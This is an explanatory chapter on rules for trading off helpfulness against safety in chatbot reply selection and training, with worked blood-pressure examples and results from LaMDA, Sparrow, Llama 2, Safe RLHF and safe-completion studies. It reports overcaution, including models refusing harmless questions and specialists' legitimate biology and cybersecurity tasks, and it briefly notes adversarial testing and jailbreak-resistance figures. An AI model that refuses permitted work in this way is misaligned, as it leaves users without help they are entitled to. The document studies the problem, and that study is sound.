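Once a system has both scores for every candidate reply, it needs a rule for choosing one. In the four rules below, hᵢ is candidate i's helpfulness score and aᵢ is the estimated probability that it is acceptable.

1. Weighted sum: send the candidate with the highest w × hᵢ + (1 − w) × aᵢ, where the weight w lies between 0 and 1.
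2. Floor: discard every candidate whose aᵢ is below a minimum t, then send the most helpful of the rest.
3. Strict priority: send the candidate with the highest aᵢ, and use hᵢ only to break ties.
4. Limit on average violations: over all conversations, make the average helpfulness of the replies sent as high as possible while keeping the average of 1 − aᵢ at or below a limit d.

Here again are the five replies to the user who missed two blood-pressure tablets, with a weighted sum for w = 0.8.

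| Candidate | Helpfulness | Probability of being acceptable | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, take all three." | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| B: one dose, and when to call a pharmacist | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| C: a bare refusal | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| D: a lecture on blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| E: "Which tablet is it?" | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Three of the rules select B. But if the language model happens not to generate B, the rules disagree about what to send instead.

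| Rule | All five candidates | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.8 | B | A |
| Floor of 0.9 | B | E |
| Strict priority | D | D |
| At most 5% violations on average | B | E 99% of the time, A 1% |

The last row assumes that the same prompt comes up many times. Always sending E would violate the standard only 4% of the time, so the system can occasionally send A without exceeding the 5% limit.

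Strict priority selects D, the lecture, because it is one or two percentage points more likely to be acceptable than replies that would help far more. This is typical of the rule, since the safest reply is often bland. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Raters found that 70% of its replies made sense, a higher share than for some large dialogue models.

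A developer can soften strict priority by treating nearly equal acceptability scores as ties. With a tolerance of 0.02, B, D and E tie, and the system picks B because it is the most helpful of the three. This sets a floor on acceptability 0.02 below the best candidate's score. If the best candidate for a hard prompt has only a 40% chance of being acceptable, the floor drops to 38% and the system still sends a reply.

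### What a weight implies

Without B, the weighted sum selects A, the reply that tells a patient to take three doses at once. A scores 0.30 higher than E on helpfulness, which adds 0.24 to its total, and 0.86 lower on acceptability, which subtracts only 0.17. The weights had the same flaw when B was available, but it did no harm because B was almost as helpful as A. A developer who tests a weight only on prompts with a good candidate may therefore never notice the problem.

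Ranking by 0.8 × h + 0.2 × a gives the same order as ranking by h − 0.25 × (1 − a). A weight of 0.8 therefore implies that sending an unacceptable reply does a quarter as much harm as replacing a perfectly helpful reply with a useless one. Few people would agree to that for advice about medicines, but the weight doesn't make this judgement about harm obvious. If sending an unacceptable reply did four times as much harm as that replacement, the weight on helpfulness would be 0.2, and E would beat A by 0.88 to 0.25.

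A weighted sum can be a sensible rule because it maximises expected value if the acceptability scores are accurate probabilities and the weight reflects the true harm. However, the same weight applies to every conversation, even though a wrong closing time does much less damage than a wrong dose.

A second limitation is that no weight selects E from the full set of five, even though E is an efficient compromise, meaning that no other candidate beats it on both scores. The sum selects D when the weight is below about 0.05, A when it is above about 0.94, and B in between.

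This is because E lies below the straight line from B to D on a plot of helpfulness against acceptability. The midpoint of that line has the same acceptability as E, 0.96, but a helpfulness of 0.60 compared with E's 0.55. Any weight that favours acceptability enough to rank E above B also ranks D above E. An acceptability floor of 0.96 does select E.

This matters little in the example, since B is nearly as acceptable as E and much more helpful. It matters more when the candidates' scores are far apart. If the choices are a full answer, a refusal and a cautious partial answer that falls below the line between the other two on a plot of the scores, a weighted sum will always pick the full answer or the refusal.

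### Floors

LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from Google, used a floor for safety and a weighted sum for quality. The same language model wrote the candidates and then scored them. The system dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that label. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the factor of 3 because it worked well on all their measures. Only safety had a floor, so the system could still trade sense for interest. A reply with a 65% chance of making sense, and certain to be specific and interesting if it did, would score 3.25. A dull reply that certainly made sense would score 3.

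Crowd workers judged replies from the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, before and after these changes. The safety test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model.

| Replies that crowd workers judged to be | Original model | With filter, ranking and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |

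The share of unsafe replies more than halved, and every measure of quality rose. But the researchers had also fine-tuned the model on 800,000 conversation turns that passed its own filters, so it isn't possible to tell from the table how much of the gain came from selecting among candidates. The table also doesn't include helpfulness. There is stronger evidence for adding safety training instead of just building a bigger model, because the fully fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters gave safe replies 93.8% of the time, more often than the original model with 137 billion.

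A common objection to floors is that they treat a reply that just misses the threshold the same as one that falls far below it. If B's acceptability score were 0.89 instead of 0.95, its weighted sum would only drop from 0.83 to 0.82, but a floor of 0.9 would reject it along with A. The user would then get a question instead of an answer, and slight noise in the scoring model could cause that switch at random.

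Floors also depend on calibration, meaning that replies scored 0.9 are acceptable 90% of the time. If only 80% are, a reply at a floor of 0.9 is twice as likely to be unacceptable as the developer intended. A floor that is right for one candidate also has to rise as the system draws more. These are good reasons to check a floor against human judgements, and perhaps to have a slower model review the candidates just below it. Neither problem justifies going back to a weighted sum, which also needs accurate scores and can let a large lead in helpfulness outweigh almost any risk.

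### Llama 2's switch

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a different use of a threshold. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, partly because the two aims might confuse a single model. It then combined their scores, both between 0 and 1, to train the chatbot:

R = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
R = helpfulness score, otherwise

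With the example's two columns as these scores, the lecture would win if Meta had tagged the blood-pressure question, because only safety would count. Without the tag, A's safety score of 0.10 replaces its helpfulness score, and B wins. If A's safety score were 0.16 instead, A would keep its helpfulness score of 0.85 and beat B.

The formula therefore gives the acceptability score strict priority on risky prompts and sets only a very low floor for it on all others. On Meta's test set, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies, which left the risky-prompt tag as the only safeguard against the other 45%.

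Strict priority gives no credit for a useful answer to a tagged prompt. This may partly explain why Llama 2 refused so many of XSTest's harmless questions, though other parts of Meta's safety training could also have caused the refusals. In Meta's human evaluation, the largest Llama 2 model beat ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts and tied on 31.5%, but a comparison with another company's chatbot can't show whether the switch was a good idea.

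### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying the two scores avoids the weighted sum's mistake without a sharp threshold, because a reply with almost no chance of being acceptable scores close to zero however helpful it is. In the example, h × a is 0.76 for B, 0.53 for E and 0.09 for A, so E ranks first when B is missing.

Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind built to answer questions, ranked its candidates in this way. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Raters compared replies in one task, and in another they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule. These judgements trained two models, one to predict preferences and one to predict whether a reply follows each rule. For every turn, Sparrow wrote four replies from memory and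 four using Google results, and sent the one with the highest

σ(p − p̄) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the candidate's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score, σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, rⱼ is the probability that the reply follows rule j, and n is the number of rules.

The root 1/n keeps many small doubts from adding up. If a harmless reply had a 98% chance of following each of 23 rules, a plain product would reduce its score to 63% of the preference term, while the root keeps it at 98%. But the root also reduces the penalty for a single serious violation. If a reply has only a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22, the rule term is still 0.82. With a preference score one point above average, this reply scores 0.60 and beats an average reply that follows every rule, which scores 0.50. A developer who cares about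 serious violations should therefore look at the lowest rⱼ as well as the average.

In human tests, reranking consistently made people more likely to prefer Sparrow's replies, and the best results came from combining it with reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to earn higher scores. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When Glaese and colleagues trained a version on preferences alone, people liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule scores and adversarial conversations to the training reduced violations.

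Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this may be because they collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. Another possible cause is that many of the people who compared replies had never worked on the rule-breaking task, so they may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke a rule.

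### Limiting the average

A developer may find it easier to say "no more than one bad reply in a hundred" than to choose a weight. The fourth rule starts from such a limit and works out the weight. It gives each violation a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and sends the candidate with the highest

hᵢ − λ × (1 − aᵢ)

λ rises when the system commits too many violations and falls when violations are below the limit, so that the system can be more helpful. The final value of λ is the rate at which average helpfulness would increase if the limit were relaxed slightly. With all five candidates, A and B tie at λ = 0.059, so allowing one more percentage point of violations would raise average helpfulness by only about 0.0006. Without B, A and E tie at λ = 0.35, and the same change would raise it by six times as much.

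For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum with w = 1/(1 + λ), so it misses the same compromises. The advantage is that the developer specifies a violation rate, which people can discuss and check, instead of an abstract weight.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this approach to train a chatbot. They asked crowd workers separately which of two replies was more helpful and which was more harmful, and whether each reply was safe in 14 categories of harm. Workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

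The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model R. The safety judgements trained a cost model C, which gives more harmful replies higher numbers. Its training loss for a pair is

−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ × C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ × C(y₂) )

where y₁ is the more harmful reply, and s is +1 for a reply that workers labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two compare each reply with an imaginary one exactly on the border of safety, which fixes the border at zero. The cost model therefore has the meaningful zero that ordinary reward models lack.

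Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but they could not guarantee this with reinforcement learning. They limited the average instead:

maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. During training, the price follows the recent average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, gives the update as

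ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × J

where J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and α sets the speed of adjustment. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an excess of 0.5 raises the price to 1.05, and a margin of 0.5 below the limit lowers it to 0.95.

The method worked well on a weak starting model, Alpaca-7B. After three rounds, the share of replies that crowd workers called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a test set that included many dangerous prompts. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the original model about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The constraint wasn't the only cause of these gains, because each round also used new data, which from the second round on included prompts that had drawn harmful replies from the previous version.

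To test the constraint, the researchers trained other models on R − ν × C with seven fixed weights ν, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight λ, according to GPT-4. This is weaker evidence for the constraint than it seems, because once λ settles at some value, a fixed weight of the same value should in theory have the same best solution. The adjustable weight may have won because it found a value that the researchers hadn't tried, or because changing the weight during training makes training easier.

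A more serious weakness of limiting average cost is that harmless replies can offset harmful ones. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1 and the limit is met, although one reply in ten is harmful. Limiting the share of harmful replies would fix this, but it wouldn't control which subjects they were about. A chatbot that answers equal numbers of questions about films and medicines could stay within a 5% limit if none of its replies about films and 10% of its replies about medicines were harmful. A developer would need a separate limit for each subject where the harm is serious.

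*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates its reply. It also describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of acceptability scores, which would address the problem of an average that looks acceptable because nine harmless replies offset one terrible one.

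Best-of-n can use the same idea by scoring each reply as hᵢ − λ × (1 − aᵢ). The developer tunes λ on past prompts until the selected replies meet the limit. Changing the limit then takes minutes and doesn't require a new training run. The developer must still check the result with human judgements, because selection favours replies whose risk the scoring model has underestimated.

### Rewards from written principles

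All these rules need an acceptability score, and developers can build one from written rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a method that the company says it has used since the launch of GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI decides what kind of reply each type of request should get. Instructions for a violent crime call for a brief refusal, a message about self-harm for a gentler one that acknowledges the person's feelings, and a harmless request for an answer.
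2. Researchers write short propositions about replies, such as "the reply is judgmental towards the user" or "the reply contains a short apology". For each type of request, combinations of these make a reply ideal, less good or unacceptable.
3. A fixed language model judges how far each proposition is true of a reply.
4. A linear model turns these judgements into one number, with weights that OpenAI fits on a small set of good and bad replies.
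5. Training adds this number to the score from a reward model that learned only about helpfulness.

The last step is a sum, but OpenAI chooses the size of the rule score differently from an ordinary weight. It makes the score just large enough to put replies in the right order on safety, so that the reward model still decides matters such as writing style. In the blood-pressure example, a penalty of just over 0.05 would put A below B. The penalty would have to exceed 0.30 to keep A below E when B is missing, and 0.70 to keep A below every other candidate. With a penalty that large, the sum works like a floor for A.

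In OpenAI's experiments, models trained with these rules were about as safe as models trained on human safety data and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI left confirming this with human evaluations to future work. It warned that replacing human judgements with a model's reduces human oversight and could amplify the model's biases.

The method covers a narrow set of behaviours. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to cover nearly all behaviours by using the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 items that a grader can score separately, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. Most items rarely mattered in their tests, so they used 89. They asked three open models to rank candidate replies in line with the constitution, fitted a weighted sum of the item scores to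 each model's rankings, then changed individual weights by hand. For each new set of weights, they kept the top-scoring candidate for every prompt and fine-tuned the model on those replies.

The fitted weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, one of the three models, despite the constitution's instruction to avoid sycophancy. This problem would have been hidden in an ordinary reward model. Replacing the positive weight with a penalty made the trained model's ratings of a poem or an argument depend much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

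Helpfulness and safety still conflicted when the weights were visible. On prompts where the more helpful reply was also the less safe one, raising the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful and more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues picked the prompts for this conflict, so some trade-off was almost inevitable. The result does show that developers can choose a point on the trade-off without collecting new comparisons, but the researchers say their method can't make that choice for them.

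### When training wastes part of the trade-off

When developers raise the weight on one objective, some of the resulting loss on the other is avoidable. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines individual training steps. Suppose, in a toy model with two adjustable parameters, that the best change for helpfulness is (1, 0) and the best change for harmlessness is (−0.5, 1). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, ordinary training moves in the direction (0.7, 0.2). The dot product of this direction and the harmlessness direction is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.15, so the step makes the model more harmful.

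The method adjusts the step towards whichever aim benefits least from it, and a setting c controls the size of the adjustment. With c = 0.4, the step becomes (0.57, 0.46). This step still improves helpfulness, and it now improves harmlessness too, because its dot product with the harmlessness direction is +0.18. An earlier version tended to overcorrect towards the less important aim, so the method also stops the correction from giving any aim more weight than the developer chose.

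Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen and Gemma models on comparisons from the Safe RLHF project, using five different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method generally gave a better combination of the two than two other methods. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, preferred the method's replies in most comparisons, but not in several where harmlessness had at least half the weight. The researchers prove that the method ends at a point where no small change would improve the original weighted sum. The method improves how training reaches that point, but the developer's weights still determine the training objective.

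### A different weight for each prompt

If one weight can't suit prompts about both poems and medicines, the system can choose a weight for each prompt. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o rated training replies for helpfulness and harmlessness and picked one of five pairs of weights, such as 1.0 and 0.0 when only helpfulness matters, or 0.5 and 0.5 for a neutral question. A reward model then learned to predict the weighted score directly. In the blood-pressure example, equal weights would fix the choice without B, giving E 0.76 and A 0.48.

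On one test set, replies from the trained Qwen model beat the original model's in 62.7% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67.9% for harmlessness. The researchers' reproduction of *Safe RLHF-V* scored 46.9% and 57.7%. Their full method also trained the model to notice risks in images, but a version without that stage still reached 58.5% and 65.1%, so the reward probably contributed a good part of the gain. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons and had also labelled the training data, which may have favoured their method.

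The way Wen and colleagues weighted the two aims seems wrong for contested cases. GPT-4o rated each reply five times, and they gave more weight to the aim it rated more consistently, which isn't necessarily the more important one. If the five ratings agree that a reply is helpful but disagree about whether it is dangerous, helpfulness gets more weight even though the reply may be dangerous.

### Adjustable standards

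A developer can also keep the combining rule fixed and change the standard for acceptability. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety scorer that takes a written policy as input along with the conversation. A film studio can write a policy that allows violence a language school would ban, and neither has to train a new scorer.

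To teach the scorer to follow the policy, the researchers wrote pairs of stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. They kept a pair only if a statistical test showed that the strict version flagged at least 95% of what the lenient one did. The scorer then learned to give the same reply a higher safety score under the lenient version. This also gave near misses intermediate scores, which partly addresses the objection to floors. The scorer's calibration error on one standard test was 0.017, compared with 0.092 for the best of the other scorers.

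Jiang and colleagues multiplied the safety score by a helpfulness score and used the product to train a chatbot for five policies. The table compares the result with that of the same training method using Llama 3.1, a general language model, as the safety scorer.

| Policy for | Safety, configurable scorer | Safety, Llama 3.1 | Helpfulness, configurable scorer | Helpfulness, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
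| Arab publisher | 0.77 | 0.92 | 4.75 | 3.80 |
| Film production | 0.81 | 0.87 | 4.93 | 3.49 |
| Game development | 0.80 | 0.87 | 4.72 | 3.59 |
| Language learning | 0.83 | 0.93 | 4.71 | 3.04 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.85 | 0.94 | 4.89 | 4.12 |

The configurable scorer's chatbot scored higher in all five cases on the researchers' overall measure, which also multiplies safety by helpfulness, but it was less safe every time. A company that required a safety score of at least 0.9 would choose the Llama 3.1 version for the publisher, the language school and the prosecutor, and neither version for the other two. Which chatbot is better depends on the rule for combining the scores, so a developer should choose that rule before looking at the results.

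Policies also don't control the scorer completely. Jiang and colleagues tested replies that broke a single rule, and the scorer flagged 84% of them under the strict policy. It still flagged 72% after they deleted that rule, and the rate dropped to about 14% only when the policy explicitly allowed the content. A company that wants a looser standard therefore has to state what it permits, because the scorer falls back on what it has learned when the policy doesn't mention something.

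Someone still has to write the policy. Sparrow's rule against medical advice would probably count B as a violation, although a pharmacy would have good reason to allow it. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote LaMDA's safety objectives for the United States and warn that no single set can fit every culture. Local policies address that problem, but they give the company that writes them a conflict of interest, because it gains from a more helpful chatbot while its users or other people may bear the harm. This is a good argument for letting companies adjust tone, subject matter and fictional violence, but not certain limits, such as those on dangerous medical advice.

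## Producing candidates that are both helpful and acceptable

Every combining rule can choose only from the replies the generator supplies. When reply B was missing from the blood-pressure example, no rule could choose a good reply, because none of the remaining ones gave the patient safe instructions for that night.

Drawing more samples is a slow way to get a reply that is both helpful and acceptable. If a language model writes a reply like B in 1% of its attempts at a prompt, sixteen samples will include at least one such reply 15% of the time. If training raises the rate to 20%, sixteen samples will include one 97% of the time. Without the training, the system would need about 355 samples to reach 97%, and that many samples would give the scoring model many more chances to overrate a bad reply.

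Changing the generator can make replies both more helpful and more acceptable. If a pool contains only a dangerous full answer and a bare refusal, the system has to sacrifice one aim for the other, whatever selection rule it uses. If the generator also writes a reply with most of the useful content and little of the risk, the system can select that reply instead.

### Between full compliance and bare refusal

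*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) grades helpfulness from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full and detailed answer). The table applies their scale to an invented question, "How do thieves steal cars without the key?"

| Type of reply | What it might contain | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The equipment and how to use it | 4 |
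| Partial answer | Which cars are most at risk, but not how thieves take them | 3 |
| General explanation | A broad overview of the commonly known methods | 3 |
| Safer alternative | How to protect a car, or how to find a locksmith | 3 |
| Clarifying question | "Are you locked out, or worried about theft?" | Unclear |
| Refusal with an explanation | The legal risks, and why the system won't go further | 2 |
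| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | 1 |

OpenAI's policy allows the general explanation for questions like this one. A partial answer works best when only one detail is dangerous, such as a quantity, because the rest of the reply can stay specific. When the danger comes from the complete procedure, a general explanation is usually better.

A safer alternative helps only if the system has guessed the user's goal correctly. Advice on steering locks, for example, is no use to a driver who is locked out. The system can ask a clarifying question instead of guessing, but this adds a turn to the conversation, and a car thief can lie. Clarifying questions are most useful when the user has little reason to lie about the missing fact, such as the name of their blood-pressure tablet.

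Users react much better to partial help than to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 query-reply pairs. General information without actionable detail reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive for asking made almost no difference.

Wester and colleagues compared four styles of denying a user's request in 2024. Participants found a short denial without reasons more frustrating and less useful than the other styles, and generally liked denials that diverted them to something else. Both studies measured approval, so they don't show whether people ended up better off. They also mainly compared ways of declining, so they are less informative about clarifying questions.

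Zheng and colleagues also found that the nine language models they examined rarely gave partial help of this kind, and that six reward models scored it too low. Developers may therefore have to correct both the generator and the ranker. If they retrain only the generator, it could write a good partial answer, but the system could still send a refusal because the ranker scored the refusal higher.

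### Earlier ways to reduce evasive replies

Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to change what the generator writes. It had two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer in the light of a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and rewrote it. After several rounds, the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers.
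2. That model wrote pairs of replies to such prompts, and a language model chose the better of each pair according to a principle. These choices replaced human harmlessness labels in training the reward model, while the helpfulness labels still came from people.

Models trained on Anthropic's earlier harmlessness labels had learned to give evasive replies. Here, a rewritten answer could engage with the request and explain what was wrong with it. The researchers also told the crowd workers who compared the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which makes the harmlessness ratings hard to compare with the earlier ones. The finished models were rarely evasive, but overtrained versions tended to scold users or add the same reassuring phrases to every reply.

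Another approach is to train on borderline prompts. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 16,000 prompts, in 44 categories, that look harmful but are safe. Language models wrote the prompts in an adversarial process, and each comes with a reply that reasons explicitly about why the request is safe in context. The researchers found needless refusals across 29 existing models. Fine-tuning on the dataset substantially reduced these refusals without making the models less safe overall.

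Developers can put the same lesson into preference pairs, as long as the pairs cover both kinds of mistake. Some pairs rank a safe reply to a harmful request above a harmful reply, and others rank a real answer to a harmless request above a refusal. If the pairs cover only one kind of mistake, a reward model may learn to prefer refusals or answers almost regardless of the request, as Tanwar and Atanasova's specialist models did. To encourage partial help, developers can add pairs that rank a refusal with a useful alternative above a bare refusal.

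A less ambitious approach improves the model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to do this by steering the model, as it writes its reply, towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This suits a developer who is satisfied with what the model refuses, but it wouldn't help a user whose harmless question the model should have answered.

### Safe-completion training

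Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its chat models to judge from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same electrical details, which someone could use to set off a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered the request that reads like a technical exercise, and included a list of components. It refused the other, which begins by asking how to light the material, although the details would be equally useful to a bomb-maker in either case.

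Safe-completion training judges the reply rather than the request. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match, and now counts a reply as unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving a procedure or helping to fix one that has failed. The user's stated intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it could give to someone else.

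Training happens in two stages:

1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the written policy for that subject. It chooses between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a short reason and alternatives. A second model removes unsafe replies. The chatbot then trains on the remaining reasoning and replies, without the policy in front of it, so it learns to apply the rules from memory.
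2. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own replies and two reward models score them from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and the other for safety (s).

The reward for each reply is

r = h × s

A serious violation has a safety score of 0, and minor ones fall in between. A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by supporting the user's underlying goals with good alternatives and a clear explanation. These invented scores for the firework request show the effect:

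| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Most of the specification | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| General guidance and an offer of safe help | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Refusal training would count the last reply as a success. Here it earns almost no reward, which pushes the model towards general guidance. GPT-5's actual reply to the neutral request declined to give the specification, referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

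Sparrow ranked finished candidates with a similar product, while OpenAI uses its product to change which replies the model writes. However, the product sets no minimum safety score. If the reply with most of the specification had a safety score of 0.70, its reward would be 0.63, higher than that of the fully compliant reply. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the formula enforces the policy strictly only if the safety score falls steeply for small violations.

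### Results by type of prompt

For a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour, and sampled four replies to each from every model. A reasoning model classified the prompts and graded the replies.

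The table shows how the models with safe-completion training compared with the refusal-trained ones. Dual-use prompts are those with an unclear purpose.

| Type of prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 grade higher | 10 points higher |

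The result for dual-use prompts matters most because it supports the argument for judging replies. When a model that can only comply or refuse mistakes a dangerous request for an innocent one, it answers in full. A model that has learned to leave out dangerous details can misjudge the user and still do little harm.

Much of the helpfulness gain on malicious prompts could come from replies that still refuse but add safety advice, because these get grade 2 while a bare refusal gets grade 1. The controlled model became slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

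The helpfulness averages leave out unsafe replies, so they cover slightly different prompts for each model. If one model answers a difficult prompt unsafely and the other gives a cautious partial answer, only the cautious reply counts towards an average.

The researchers also graded how harmful the unsafe replies were. In both comparisons, unsafe replies from the model with safe-completion training tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies to these prompts, so the total number of moderately or highly harmful replies fell by more than these percentages suggest. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a grade.

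A language model assigned these grades, and OpenAI's own policy defined safety. Yuan and colleagues therefore had people compare replies to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing the policy.

| Human judgement | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
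| Average safety, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Reply is the more helpful one | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Average safety differed only slightly, but the share of clearly unsafe replies fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half in the other comparison. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together.

Excluding ties, the safe-completion model won about 64% of the helpfulness judgements in both comparisons, so GPT-5 Thinking's greater general ability may not explain much of its lead over o3. The controlled comparison is good evidence that safe-completion training can make replies more helpful without making them less safe. Its main limitations are that OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test, and that the reviewers had not asked the questions themselves.

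### Figures from late 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how several of the company's models handle clearly harmful and clearly benign requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the table, harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests where the reply assisted the harm. API figures are for the model without a system prompt, and claude.ai figures are for Anthropic's consumer chatbot, which has one.

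| Model | Harmful compliance, API | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For every model, the system prompt reduced harmful compliance and increased over-refusal, as the signal-detection account predicts for an instruction that moves the cut-off. By that account's formulas, Opus 5's sensitivity is about 4.9 without the system prompt and 4.8 with it, while its bias drops from 0.7 to 0.2. These values are approximate because a harmless reply in Anthropic's test can be a safe redirection as well as a refusal.

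Fable 5.1's higher rate of harmful compliance on the API came mostly from questions about illegal drugs, and it shows how partial help can still be judged unacceptable. In one case, the model declined to give a dose for an injection, then described in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted such replies as failures, even though many discouraged drug use. A public-health worker might well consider the same reply the best one available.

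All these figures exclude the separate safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so users may see many more refusals than the figures suggest. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Specialists saw far more refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in one test and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another.

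Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but it still expects them to block some harmless uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a workaround for organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity, which can apply through a verification programme to use Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

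OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 did, and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless caveats. OpenAI's main safety measure is the safe completion rate, the share of conversations in which its policy allows the model's reply and actions. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a separate set of cybersecurity requests designed to get around a model's safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

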